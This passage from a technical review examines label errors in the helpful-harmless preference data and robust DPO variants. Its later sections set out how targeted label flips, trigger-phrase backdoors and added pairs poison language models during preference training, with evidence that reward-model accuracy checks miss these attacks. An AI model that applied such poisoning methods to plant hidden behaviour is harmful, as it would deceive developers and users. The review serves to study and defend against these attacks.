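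On dialogue, the method estimated the noise rate and detected individual flips almost perfectly. On film reviews with 40 percent of pairs flipped, the same method at the same setting had estimated a noise rate of only 24 percent and missed almost half of the flipped pairs. The better result on dialogue is unexpected because dialogue is the harder task.

The likely reason is that the two replies in a Golden HH pair are easy to tell apart. The chosen replies come from GPT-4, which has a recognisable style, and the rejected ones come from Anthropic's much earlier models. When Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on Golden HH with DPO and no added label flips, it ordered 98.9 percent of test pairs correctly. The larger Pythia-2.8B reached 63.6 percent on the original data, or about 77 percent after a correction for wrong test labels, and cleaner labels alone cannot account for a gap that large.

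A model can therefore score well by learning which reply GPT-4 wrote, without judging helpfulness. Flipped pairs are then easy to identify, because the GPT-4 reply carries the "rejected" label. The noise formula is more accurate when the model is this confident. If a model gives correct labels a probability of 0.99 and flipped ones 0.01, then at a true rate of 40 percent and γ = 2 the formula returns 39.6 percent, much closer to the true rate than its estimate for the less confident model in the film-review example.

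Golden HH thus fairly tests whether a loss can ignore labels that plainly contradict everything else in the data, but it does not test well whether the loss can find the errors crowdworkers make when comparing two similar replies from similar models.

### Flips that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues used Golden HH for a different purpose. They used a formula to calculate each pair's flip probability from length and other features. They then flipped every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8, making all of those labels wrong, and left the other labels unchanged. They adjusted the formula so that the flipped pairs made up 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data.

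Their proposed remedy, FA-DPO, uses the flip-aware loss that Chowdhury and colleagues had set aside, but gives each pair its own flip rate:

−log[(1 − ε(x))σ(z) + ε(x)σ(−z)]

A small logistic model predicts ε(x) from features of the pair. Training begins with ordinary DPO and then alternates between updating the logistic model and updating the language model. When the predicted ε(x) exceeds one half, the language model is trained on the opposite of the labeled preference. The table gives accuracy on unflipped test pairs and the win rate against the reference model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

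| Flipped | DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | rDPO accuracy | rDPO win rate | FA-DPO accuracy | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 96.8% | 77.3% | 99.6% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 96.7% | 82.8% | 99.2% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 87.8% | 53.6% | 98.1% | 82.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 73.7% | 58.1% | 99.0% | 87.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 56.8% | 54.1% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

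A model that had learned the flipping rule perfectly and applied it to new pairs would score 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent. DPO scored close to that, at 93.5, 83.5, 73.3 and 58.6 percent. It seems to have learned to prefer GPT-4's reply in general, but the other reply when the pair has certain features. A model cannot learn such an exception from random flips, because no feature predicts them.

With 10 percent flips, DPO's win rate fell from 87 to 34 percent, far more than the loss of accuracy, leaving the model well below its starting point. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, made worse by the different distributions of the chosen and rejected replies. The selected pairs may also have resembled the replies the model tends to write, in which case a rule learned from a tenth of the data would affect most of its output. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it has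 no run with random flips at the same rate for comparison.

The win rates are also erratic. As flips rose from 10 to 40 percent, cDPO's win rate went from 57 to 62 to 38 to 49 percent. The researchers start from a randomly initialised formula, so each flip rate may involve a different sort of pair. Small changes in training also affected win rates. Two FA-DPO runs at 20 percent flips had accuracies of 98.6 and 98.4 percent but win rates of 70 and 83 percent.

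FA-DPO's recovery is impressive, but the test suits it. The label flips and FA-DPO's correction came from the same family of formulas, although the match was not exact because the flips also depended on features other than length, and FA-DPO's logistic model could use only the length features. The initial DPO phase was important because it lets the language model learn the general pattern first, and that pattern is unusually easy to learn on Golden HH. Without this phase, accuracy at 20 percent flips was between 77 and 85 percent.

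Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, made the comparison missing from Xu's paper, using the original helpful-harmless data. They trained Pythia-2.8B with labels flipped either at random or by length, to make shorter replies look better. Their method, GAPO, briefly shifts the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a batch. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink most under this shift. The figures are held-out accuracy.

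| Flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

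With random flips, GAPO's lead over Dr. DPO is at most 1 point. Dr. DPO's five figures match Wu's after rounding, which suggests that Cho and colleagues reused them instead of replicating the results independently. GAPO also reduces the weight of flipped pairs only slightly. In a run with 20 percent random flips, flipped pairs had 17 percent less weight than correct ones at the end of the first pass through the data, which lowered their share of the total weight from 20 to about 17 percent.

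Flipping labels by length lowered DPO's accuracy far more than flipping them at random. Flipping 10 percent of the labels by length lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 1 point for flipping 10 percent at random and 6.3 points for flipping 40 percent at random.

An invented example shows how so few flips can do this. Chosen replies in this dataset are usually longer, so suppose that the longer reply is preferred in 55 percent of pairs. Flipping 10 percent of the labels at random reduces this to 54 percent. Flipping the same number only in pairs where the longer reply was preferred reduces it to 45 percent, so the labels now favor shorter replies. A model that relied partly on length to tell good replies from bad would apply this reversed cue to the test data.

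Dr. DPO resisted the length-based flips at 10 percent but fell below DPO from 20 percent upwards, and at 30 and 40 percent it did worse than random guessing. Its weighting favours pairs that agree with what the model has already learned, so once the model has learned to prefer short replies, Dr. DPO gives more weight to the flipped pairs than to the correct ones. GAPO declined more gradually, perhaps partly because it scores replies by their average log-probability per token, which makes the score less sensitive to length.

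### Does the kind of error matter?

Gao and colleagues' conclusion that only the noise rate matters holds for the errors they simulated. In all three of their conditions, the better reply remained more likely to win at every reward gap, and no visible feature of the text predicted which reply an error would favour. Such errors partly cancel out when a model learns from many similar pairs. In the newer experiments, the flipped labels follow a feature that a model can recognise, such as length, and the model learns that feature more thoroughly with more data.

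Cho's table is the most direct evidence because it holds the model and the dataset constant. But the paper reports no repeated runs for it, and DPO's accuracy under length-based flips rises from 51.7 to 54.3 percent when the flip rate doubles, which must be an accident of training or of how the pairs were selected. The table also covers only ranking, not win rates. Still, the gap between the two kinds of flip at a 10 percent rate is several times larger than that 2.6-point rise, and Xu's results on Golden HH support the same conclusion.

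Which remedy can work also depends on the kind of error, as Gao's filtering results showed. Discarding close pairs helps when annotators err on those pairs, but it does nothing about random flips. It would do little about a bias towards short or long replies if that bias also affected pairs with a clear difference in quality.

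## Errors already in the helpful-harmless data, and what happens when they are removed

There is no list of which labels from Anthropic's crowdworkers are wrong, so researchers have to infer them from disagreement, which can also have causes other than error.

### How Anthropic collected the labels

Bai and colleagues recruited crowdworkers through the online work platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, hoping that many varied judgments would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked set. However, about 20 people supplied roughly 80 percent of the data at one stage, so their individual habits could affect a large share of the labels.

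The helpful part makes up about 118,000 of the 162,000 comparisons. Workers on this part had written instructions to reward honesty as well as helpfulness, to favour the kind of answer a friend or an expert would give, and to distrust statistics and web links, which the model often invented. In the harmless part, workers picked the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from it, so these dialogues tended to get worse as they went on.

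The helpful and harmless parts of the data reward conflicting qualities. For example, a detailed plan for a bank robbery is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one part ranked pairs from the other much worse than chance. Anyone who judges the harmless part by helpfulness will therefore count many correct labels as errors.

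Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest preference, which removed some of the closest calls. They gave the rest equal weight, which ignored information that could separate hesitant choices from confident ones.

The usual quality checks worked poorly. The researchers had workers review one another's choices, but workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because their pairs were harder to judge. The researchers eventually selected workers by how well they wrote, assuming that good writers would also be good judges.

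Anthropic's researchers later compared their own labels with the crowdworkers' on about 320 test pairs, and the two groups agreed only about 63 percent of the time. The researchers suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their preference models also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is possible because a model trained on many labels can average out the mistakes in individual ones.

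Mistakes that most workers share do not average out. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they noticed that workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. A reward model trained on those workers' labels would learn the same preference.

### Correct labels on bad replies

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) independently audited the harmless part of Anthropic's data. They read a random sample of 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as more harmless, and sorted them by what the model had written.

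| Kind of chosen conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refuses for safety reasons or explains the problem | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: the model writes nonsense, repeats the question or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the model complies or expresses harmful opinions, but the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

The auditors accepted the crowdworkers' comparisons and asked only whether the chosen reply was good in itself, so these figures do not measure label errors. If one reply explains how to steal a car and the other adds how to hurt its owner, the first is correctly labelled as less harmful. The auditors' standard was fairly strict, since they counted a request for clarification as unhelpful. Some prompts were merely odd, such as one worker's question about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

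The audit matters more for the reference model, which is usually trained on the chosen replies. If the sample is representative, about 88 percent of the examples from the harmless part, or 24 percent of all examples, train the model to write something harmful or useless. Correcting flipped labels would do little to help, because in most of these pairs the rejected reply is probably no better. Golden HH, the curated version, addresses this problem by substituting replies from GPT-4.

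Chehbouni and colleagues also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, while "American" and "young" were more common in the helpful part. They trained three small models on the dataset with DPO and found that this could make the models refuse innocent questions about some groups more readily than about others. This difference in refusals can arise even when every comparison is labelled correctly.

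### Where the 25 percent figure comes from

Fujisawa and colleagues cite three earlier works, including Wu's paper on Dr. DPO, for their figure of over 25 percent inconsistent feedback. Feedback can be inconsistent without being wrong, and several quite different measurements give numbers near 25 percent.

One way to estimate the share of wrong labels is to start from Bai's 63 percent agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. If the researchers were always right, 37 percent of the crowdworkers' labels in that sample would be wrong. If both groups made independent errors equally often, each would be wrong about 25 percent of the time, because 0.755² + 0.245² is about 0.63. The sample is small, so the agreement rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the second estimate could be anywhere from 20 to 30 percent.

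Reward model scores can also disagree with the labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's score and averaged the difference across the ten models. This average, which they called the preference strength, was negative for about 25 percent of the training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected reply higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

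GPT-4 then relabeled the validation pairs, which were split into groups of 500 by preference strength. GPT-4's labels matched 95.6 percent of the original labels in the group with the highest preference strength, 54.4 percent in the group with strength near zero, and 16.4 percent in the group with the lowest strength.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found a similar split with a single reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. An earlier version, trained on other data, agreed with 57 percent of the helpful-harmless labels. After training on those labels as well, it agreed with 74 percent and disagreed with 26 percent. The abstract links the 26 percent to parts of the dataset where language models disagreed with people, but the results give it for the whole dataset.

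They also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the pairs. It agreed with 86 percent of the labels that the reward model had matched both before and after training on this data, but with only 34 percent of those the reward model had contradicted both times. Weighting all the groups by size, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the crowdworkers on about 30 percent of pairs, which matches the 28 to 30 percent in Gao's list of AI labellers. By the same calculation, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model agreed in rejecting about 16 percent of the human labels. These totals are approximate because GPT-4 Turbo rated some pairs as ties.

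Fujisawa and colleagues later applied Hölder-DPO's formula to the original data and estimated a noise rate of about 25 percent.

| Source | What disagrees with the crowdworkers' labels | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic's researchers, about 320 pairs | 37% |
| Gao and colleagues' list | AI labellers | 28–30% |
| Revel and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | About 30% (calculated) |
| Revel and colleagues | A reward model trained on the labels | 26% |
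| Wang and colleagues | The average of ten reward models trained on the labels | About 25% |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Noise estimate from a language model trained on the labels | About 25% |

Each of the last three rows comes from models that learned from the same labels, so the rows are not independent confirmation. A reward model that matches 75 percent of labels contradicts the other 25 percent, whatever the reason.

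### When disagreement is an error

The calibration of Bai's preference models suggests that disagreement with the labels may not always reflect errors. The models were very well calibrated on the helpful data, where replies given a 70 percent chance of winning won about 70 percent of the time. If annotators sincerely split 75 to 25 on every pair, a perfect model would predict the majority choice and disagree with a quarter of the labels, even though nobody had made a mistake. Random label flips would also leave the model calibrated, because it would learn probabilities closer to 50 percent. The disagreement rate therefore cannot distinguish flipped labels from sincere minority votes.

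Hölder-DPO's noise estimate has the same difficulty, and on film reviews with many flipped labels it was also far too low.

Some labels are hard to explain except as mistakes. In one of Wang's examples, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen reply is "That's a tough one", while the rejected one offers a paragraph of sensible study tips. The average score gap is −5.86, at which a Bradley-Terry annotator would pick the worse reply about once in 350 comparisons. In another example, both replies are short questions to someone planning a running routine. The gap is 0.0027, so either label would be reasonable. Counting negative gaps gives one just below zero the same weight as one of −5.86.

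Even a single person's answer may not express a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should check whether an annotation records a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on survey research since the 1960s in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

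They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something.
- People construct a preference on the spot when they judge by whatever happens to stand out, so another wording may change the answer.
- Measurement artifacts come from the task itself, for example when an annotator misunderstands it or reads carelessly.
- A genuine preference stays fairly stable across time and wording.

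To test this, they looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once. The helpful-harmless data has few such repeats, so they used two other datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of closely matching pairs. One annotator rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another with the same meaning.

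The researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had scored identical content inconsistently. They classified 57 percent as non-attitudes, 32 percent as constructed preferences, 9 percent as artifacts and 2 percent as genuine but unsettled preferences. These percentages describe only inconsistent ratings. The classification is partly circular, because the definition of a non-attitude includes content that offers no plausible basis for a preference, so inconsistent ratings of a bland greeting fall into that category almost automatically.

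These results show that instability is common, but they do not give an error rate for the helpful-harmless data. Choosing between two replies can be easier than rating one on a 100-point scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. Repeated ratings also do not reveal differences in interpretation between annotators. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" can each be consistent and still disagree. Such differences are likely because Bai left the word open to interpretation.

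Whether a minority vote counts as an error also depends on why developers ask annotators. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), annotators may extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the wider public. If they extend the designers' judgment, a crowdworker who departs from the considered view of Anthropic's researchers has made an error. If they provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a web address exists, a label can be wrong even when everyone agrees with it. But if they represent the public on whether a joke goes too far, a sincere minority vote is part of the answer. The paper recommends separating these dimensions and collecting labels for each in a way that suits it, whereas the helpful-harmless data combines them in a single choice.

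### Corrected losses without added flips

If the errors already in the data did serious damage, a loss designed to resist them should beat DPO on the original labels. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by training two models and measuring how much each method improved the reference model's win rate against the dataset's chosen replies.

| Method | GPT-2-large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
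| cDPO (ε = 0.1) | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO (ε = 0.1) | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The figures are relative improvements, so the gap between rDPO and DPO is smaller than it looks. For Llama-2-7b, rDPO's win rate is 1.512/1.458, or about 1.04, times DPO's. If the reference model had won 40 percent of comparisons, DPO would have won 58.3 percent and rDPO 60.5 percent. All three Llama figures are also multiples of 1/166, so the reference model may have won 166 comparisons, DPO 242 and rDPO 251, only nine more than DPO.

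The researchers chose ε by running rDPO at four values, from 0.1 to 0.4, and comparing accuracy on part of the test set. They ran cDPO only at the value that worked best for rDPO, which gave rDPO a slight advantage. That value was 0.1, the lowest they tried and well below the usual estimate of 25 percent. The data may contain fewer random flips than that estimate, but rDPO becomes less stable as ε rises, so a low setting might win even if the true rate were higher. In Wu's experiment with the original labels, rDPO won slightly fewer comparisons than DPO. Together, the two experiments do not establish that rDPO helps on this data.

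Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, start from a different picture of the errors. Their method, R³M, treats wrong labels as sparse outliers, which means that most labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and a few depart from it by an arbitrary amount. It gives each pair its own correction δ and minimises

−log σ(z + δ) + λ|δ|

A large δ can explain away a label that contradicts the model, but the second term charges for it. For a fixed margin z, the best correction is

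δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − z)

At λ = 0.75, one of the values tried for dialogue, δ stays at zero unless z falls below −1.10. Below that point, δ rises just enough to keep z + δ at −1.10, which holds the pair's weight in training at 0.75. R³M is therefore DPO with each pair's weight capped at λ. A flipped label with a margin of −6 has a weight of 0.998 under DPO and 0.75 under R³M, whereas Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO reduce its weight almost to zero.

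The researchers trained Llama-2 7B on the original dialogue labels and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare its replies with the reference model's on 800 prompts. A reply won only if Claude preferred it in both presentation orders. For the filtering baseline, they trained a DPO model, kept only the pairs whose margin under that model exceeded a threshold, and trained a second model on those pairs. The table also includes results on summaries of Reddit posts. The dialogue losses are calculated from the paper's two scores.

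| Method | Dialogue wins | Dialogue losses | Summary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| R³M | 64.1% | 11.5% | 62.1% |
| SLiC | 62.3% | 11.5% | 58.4% |
| DPO with dropout | 61.9% | 15.0% | 53.9% |
| DPO | 59.9% | 11.2% | 57.7% |
| Filtering, then DPO | 55.1% | 20.2% | 62.6% |

R³M won 34 more dialogue comparisons than DPO and lost about three more, so its advantage comes from ties that became wins. If the two results were independent, the margin of error on the difference in win rates would be almost 5 points, slightly more than the observed difference of 4.3 points.

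Bukharin and colleagues take the results as evidence that the dataset contains noisy labels. But R³M gave a positive δ to only 1.2 percent of dialogue pairs, and with the settings they tried, each of those lost at most a quarter of its weight. Such a small change seems unlikely to raise the win rate by 4 points by itself. Chance or the extra tuning of λ may account for much of the gain.

The flagged pairs appear to include real mistakes. Claude 3 agreed with their labels less often than with the labels on other pairs. In simulated robot tasks, where the researchers knew the true rewards, a much higher share of flagged pairs than unflagged pairs had wrong labels. But the ceiling applies only to pairs that the model ranks firmly against their labels, and changing λ changes how many qualify, so 1.2 percent is not an estimate of the noise rate.

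The method's theory does not guarantee that the reward error will approach zero when 25 percent of the labels are wrong. The bound on the squared reward error contains a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of wrong labels and n is the number of pairs. This term approaches zero only if the share of wrong labels does, so at a fixed 25 percent it stays constant however much data the researchers collect.

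### Removing or reversing suspect labels

To test how the suspect pairs affect a model, Wang and colleagues sorted the training data by preference strength, divided it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than random guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two scored about 50 percent, and the models trained on the remaining tenths were all useful. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths and trained again, accuracy improved substantially.

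They conclude that these labels are mostly incorrect but still contain usable information. The improvement does not prove that the labels are incorrect, because reversing labels that contradict the majority pattern would improve predictions of majority preferences whether those labels were slips or sincere minority opinions. GPT-4's judgments contradicted most labels in the lowest group, which makes real errors more likely, but its judgments may also reflect the majority's taste.

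The team also softened labels, using the cDPO formula for a reward model, and required larger score gaps on pairs with a stronger preference. They report that reward models trained with their methods made reinforcement learning more stable and improved the final language model. Softening helped considerably even on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, where the labels are least in doubt. With ordinary labels, the training loss on those pairs fell quickly to zero while the validation loss rose, a sign that the model was learning superficial patterns. Softening prevented this, so a gain from softened labels is not evidence that the labels were wrong.

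Removing suspect pairs has given mixed results. Fujisawa and colleagues deleted the pairs that Hölder-DPO had flagged in the original dialogue data and found that performance improved across training methods. Plain DPO on the cleaned data outperformed Hölder-DPO on the original data. A plausible reason is that wrong labels still influence Hölder-DPO early in training, and deleting the flagged pairs beforehand avoids this.

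Bukharin's filtering baseline also removed pairs using a trained model's margins, yet it lowered the dialogue win rate by almost 5 points and nearly doubled the losses. On summaries it raised the win rate by about the same amount. Fujisawa's Hölder-DPO procedure may have done better on dialogue because it removes different pairs. A filter that keeps only margins above a positive threshold discards close pairs with correct labels as well as pairs with suspect ones, while Hölder-DPO removes only the pairs whose labels are least plausible under the model. If removing difficult pairs were enough, Bukharin's filter should have helped with dialogue too. This is only weak evidence that Fujisawa's procedure removed real errors, since the models and judges also differed.

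*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorts the data in a third way, by training loss. It calls the half of the helpful-harmless pairs with the lowest loss "robust" and the half with the highest loss "non-robust". Reward models learned faster and generalised better from the robust half. But the non-robust half is twice as large as the usual estimate of all wrong labels, so it probably contains many correctly labelled pairs whose loss is high because they are hard.

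Revel and colleagues found that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo tended to reject the same human labels, although the two had been trained separately. They conclude that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the crowdworkers'. If so, deleting labels that a trained model rates as implausible will make the data agree more closely with a language-model judge. The win rate could then rise even if the deleted labels were sincere and reasonable.

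New human labels would separate these explanations better. If five people relabeled the exchange about studying for a test, nearly all should reject the original label. If people sincerely split 75 to 25 over a pair, about one in four would choose the minority reply again. A useful control would delete the same number of equally close pairs whose labels the model accepts. If performance rose by as much, the gain would have come from removing close calls.

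Cleaning can also change which values the data reflects. In PluriHarms, annotators who were less consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in 18.6 percent of cases, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. The remaining annotators may have judged more carefully, but they were also stricter, and a model trained on their ratings would probably refuse more requests.

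## Flips chosen to do damage

A careless annotator mislabels pairs more or less at random, but a malicious one can choose which labels to flip. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) models this as an adversary who inspects the data before corrupting a limited share of the labels. rDPO's guarantee does not cover such an adversary because it assumes random flips at a known rate. *SquareχPO* (2025) describes this as a weaker kind of corruption than allowing a share of the labels to be wrong in any pattern.

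### Why chosen flips add up

The difference is easiest to calculate for log-linear models, whose features stay fixed during training. Let v be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. A correctly labelled pair pulls the weights towards v with strength βσ(−z), where z is the margin. If someone flips the label, the pair pushes them away from v with strength βσ(z). Since σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to 1, the flip shifts the pair's gradient by exactly

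βv

whatever the model has learned so far. At a margin of 3, a pull of 0.05 becomes a push of 0.95. At a margin of 0, a pull of 0.5 becomes a push of 0.5. The total change is 1 in both cases, before multiplying by βv. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves this result and treats an attack as a sum of such shifts.

The length of v therefore limits how much harm one flip can do. A flip changes almost nothing when the two answers are nearly identical, but it can do a lot of harm when they are very different, even if they are equally good.

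Suppose that in each of 10,000 flipped pairs, one response mentions a certain brand and the other does not, and that annotators originally chose each kind equally often. Each flip moves the weight on brand mentions one unit up or down. Random flips mostly cancel, leaving a net shift of around 100 units, whereas an attacker who picks only flips that favour the brand shifts the weight by 10,000 units. On features that mark good responses, random flips add up instead of cancelling, but they only weaken the right preference, multiplying it by 1 − 2ε.

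The paper also gives a minimum number of flips for an attacker who wants to produce a particular model. If g is the total gradient of the clean data at that model, and no feature vector is longer than 1, the attacker needs at least |g|/(2β) flips. Reducing β does little to raise this minimum, because g also contains a factor of β that cancels most of the effect. Making that many flips does not guarantee success, because some models cannot be produced by any set of flips. Deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that works for every dataset.

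Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, compared random and chosen flips on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit votes. They flipped 30 percent of the labels in each case and calculated the KL divergence between the DPO model trained on clean labels and the one trained on flipped labels. Random flips gave a divergence of 0.041. Flipping the pairs with the longest v gave 0.155, and flips aimed at a specific opposite model gave 0.289, about seven times the figure for random flips.

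### Damage from flipped labels

*RLHFPoison* tested an attack meant to make answers longer. The experiment used LLaMA-7B, PPO and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, with 5 percent of the labels flipped.

| Training labels | Average answer length (tokens) | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers | Reward model's accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% | 69.9% |
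| 5% flipped at random | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% | 69.9% |
| 5% selected flips | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% | 69.0% |

The selected flips lengthened answers by 36 percent and the random ones by 16 percent. The random flips were drawn only from pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter, so the gap between selected and fully random flips is probably wider. Selected flips did less harm to safety than random ones and lowered the reward model's accuracy by only one point. A developer who monitored only that accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

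Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues ran a similar comparison with DPO in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), using about 42,500 pairs from the harmless part of Anthropic's data. On Mistral 7B, flipping 25 percent of the labels, chosen to do damage, had the same effect as flipping 50 percent at random, which is equivalent to replacing every label with a coin toss.

Attackers needed to poison far fewer pairs when they could also add a trigger, a phrase in the prompt that switches on the bad behaviour. This is more than a label flip, because it changes the text. With 0.5 percent of the pairs selected and poisoned, or about 212 pairs, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers at 3.42 out of 5 after five training passes through the data. Reaching a similar score, 3.43, with randomly chosen pairs required poisoning 4 percent of them. Selecting pairs had a smaller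 advantage when a reward model trained on clean data measured harm, with scores of 2.46 for the 212 selected pairs and 3.02 for the random 4 percent. The attacker in these experiments had much more access to the developer's model than an annotator would. Lower values of β and more passes through the data made the models easier to poison.

### Damage from newly written pairs

Flips cannot directly teach a model to praise a certain company if no response in the dataset does so, but an attacker who can contribute new pairs can include responses that praise it.

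Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added 2,000 pairs to the 44,000 in a helpful subset of Anthropic's data. The added pairs made up 4.6 percent of the preference data and 2.3 percent of the fine-tuning data, and were meant to make the model mention one of six targets, such as Coca Cola or refugees, positively or negatively. The researchers then trained an 11-billion-parameter model in three rounds. In each round the model wrote 32 replies per prompt and learned from the one the reward model scored highest.

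When the attack aimed for positive sentiment, the final models praised the target in at least 95 percent of their replies to test prompts, for all six targets. Negative sentiment was harder to instil. The models portrayed Pfizer negatively in only 0.6 percent of replies, and refugees in 1.9 percent. The reward models' accuracy on clean test pairs stayed at about 72 percent, so this check again did not detect the attack. The trained model's replies would have exposed it, however, because they mentioned the target even when the prompt was unrelated.

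Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned model's early replies, and it rarely selected those that mentioned the target. They suggest taking the reward model's data and the fine-tuning data from different sources. This defence is harder to apply to DPO, which has no separate reward model to screen what the language model learns.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) measured how the effect grows with the attacker's share of the data. They added a trigger phrase to some prompts in the helpful-harmless data and replaced the chosen responses with versions that mentioned a target. When they altered 3 percent of the pairs, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions, averaged over four targets, by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant of 22 models and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Without the trigger, most models behaved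 almost normally.

They then varied the share r from 0.01 to 5 percent for three models and two targets. The frequency f of mentions roughly followed

log f = a·r + b

with a between 58 and 183. Each additional percentage point of poisoned data therefore multiplied the frequency by between 1.8 and 6.2. The fit explained 89 to 99 percent of the variation in five of the six cases and 71 percent in the other.

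Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially, but when 0.1 percent of the data is poisoned, their formula predicts that the frequency of target mentions rises by only 6 to 20 percent of its starting value, which was below 1 percent. The formula fails at the upper end. For Llama-3-8B and the target "Trump", it predicts mentions in about 190 percent of answers at a 3 percent share, whereas the measured rise was 86 percentage points. The formula is useful between these extremes, where slightly more poisoned data makes the attack much more effective.

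In theory, too, the attacker's share of the data matters more than the number of corrupted pairs. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on the number of new pairs an attacker needs, which grows with the size of the existing dataset. Their results also suggest that DPO stays closer to the reference model than RLHF does when the attacker's target is far from that model.

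*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10 percent of the helpful-harmless pairs to make models speak negatively about AI. DPO training on this data made both tested models do so more often on new prompts, even though their helpful-harmless benchmark scores improved. But the models learned to rank the attacker's responses higher more reliably than they learned to write them.

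### A defence that discards the most influential pairs

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a defence based on the fixed gradient shift that a flip causes. The length of βv is the same whichever response is labelled "chosen", so a developer can calculate it for every pair before training, without knowing which labels are wrong. Their Trim-K method deletes the K pairs with the largest values, whether or not their labels were flipped, and trains DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

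The guarantee holds for any placement of up to K flips among N pairs. The gradient under Trim-K differs from that of DPO on the full clean data by at most

B + Kδ/(N − K)

where δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs and B is the error from deleting pairs that may have been correct. If the loss also has enough curvature, the trained weights stay close to those from clean training. The developer has to set K at least as high as the true number of flips.

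This does not prove that trimming beats plain DPO. Yang and colleagues show that B is at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K highest scores. K flips can shift the average gradient of plain DPO by at most S/N, which is always less than the limit for Trim-K when B is replaced by its upper bound. If every pair has a score of 1 and K is 20 percent of the data, the limits are 0.65 with trimming and 0.20 without. Trimming has the better guarantee only if the deleted pairs resemble the rest closely enough to make B small. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not rank the methods.

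The results on helpful-harmless data are equally modest. The table shows the KL divergence from the clean DPO model on held-out pairs, where lower is better. Each value is averaged over three runs with 6,000 training pairs each. The "penalty" discourages the weights from moving away from the reference model's.

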